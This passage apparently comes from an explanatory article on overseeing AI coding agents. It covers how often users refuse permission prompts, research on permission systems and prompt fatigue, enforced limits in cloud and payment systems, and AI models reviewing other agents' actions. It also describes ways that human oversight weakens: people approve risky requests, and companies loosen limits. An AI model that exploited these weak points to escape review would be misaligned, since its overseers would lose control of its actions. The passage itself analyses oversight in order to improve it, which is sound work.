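Refusal rates appear to support them, since users of Claude Code refuse only about 3% to 7% of its permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless. Yan's experiment was a better test because it included requests that a careful person ought to refuse, and participants approved most of those. They had no real files or customers to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

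Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they examined tended either to rely on an AI reviewer that gave the user little information or control, or to prompt the user frequently. Earlier research on permissions shows that people overwhelmed by prompts grant too much. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems proposed by other researchers. Many of these reduced the effort required of users, wrote permissions as formal rules, or enforced them without relying on a model's judgement, but none fully achieved all three.

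The disagreement is therefore about what can replace individual approvals. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a person must either check everything or trust the model, and they expect monitoring, audits and enforced limits to provide most of the oversight. Cloud and payment systems already have limits that apply whether or not a person is paying attention. Azure will reject a rollback by an agent with only Reader access, and Visa compares a shop's charge with the amount the agent requested.

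Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may come to depend on more AI to review complex AI systems. Coding agents are already moving in that direction, with models reviewing actions in Claude Code and Cursor. A person can still read the logs or change the settings, but no longer decides on most actions.

Enforced limits are less likely to weaken than a tired reviewer's attention, but people can remove them. AWS has already relaxed DevOps Agent's limits in stages, and Greenlight, the service it previewed in December, could also reduce the need for approvals. Customers write the rules Greenlight enforces, so a company under pressure from faster competitors can loosen them.
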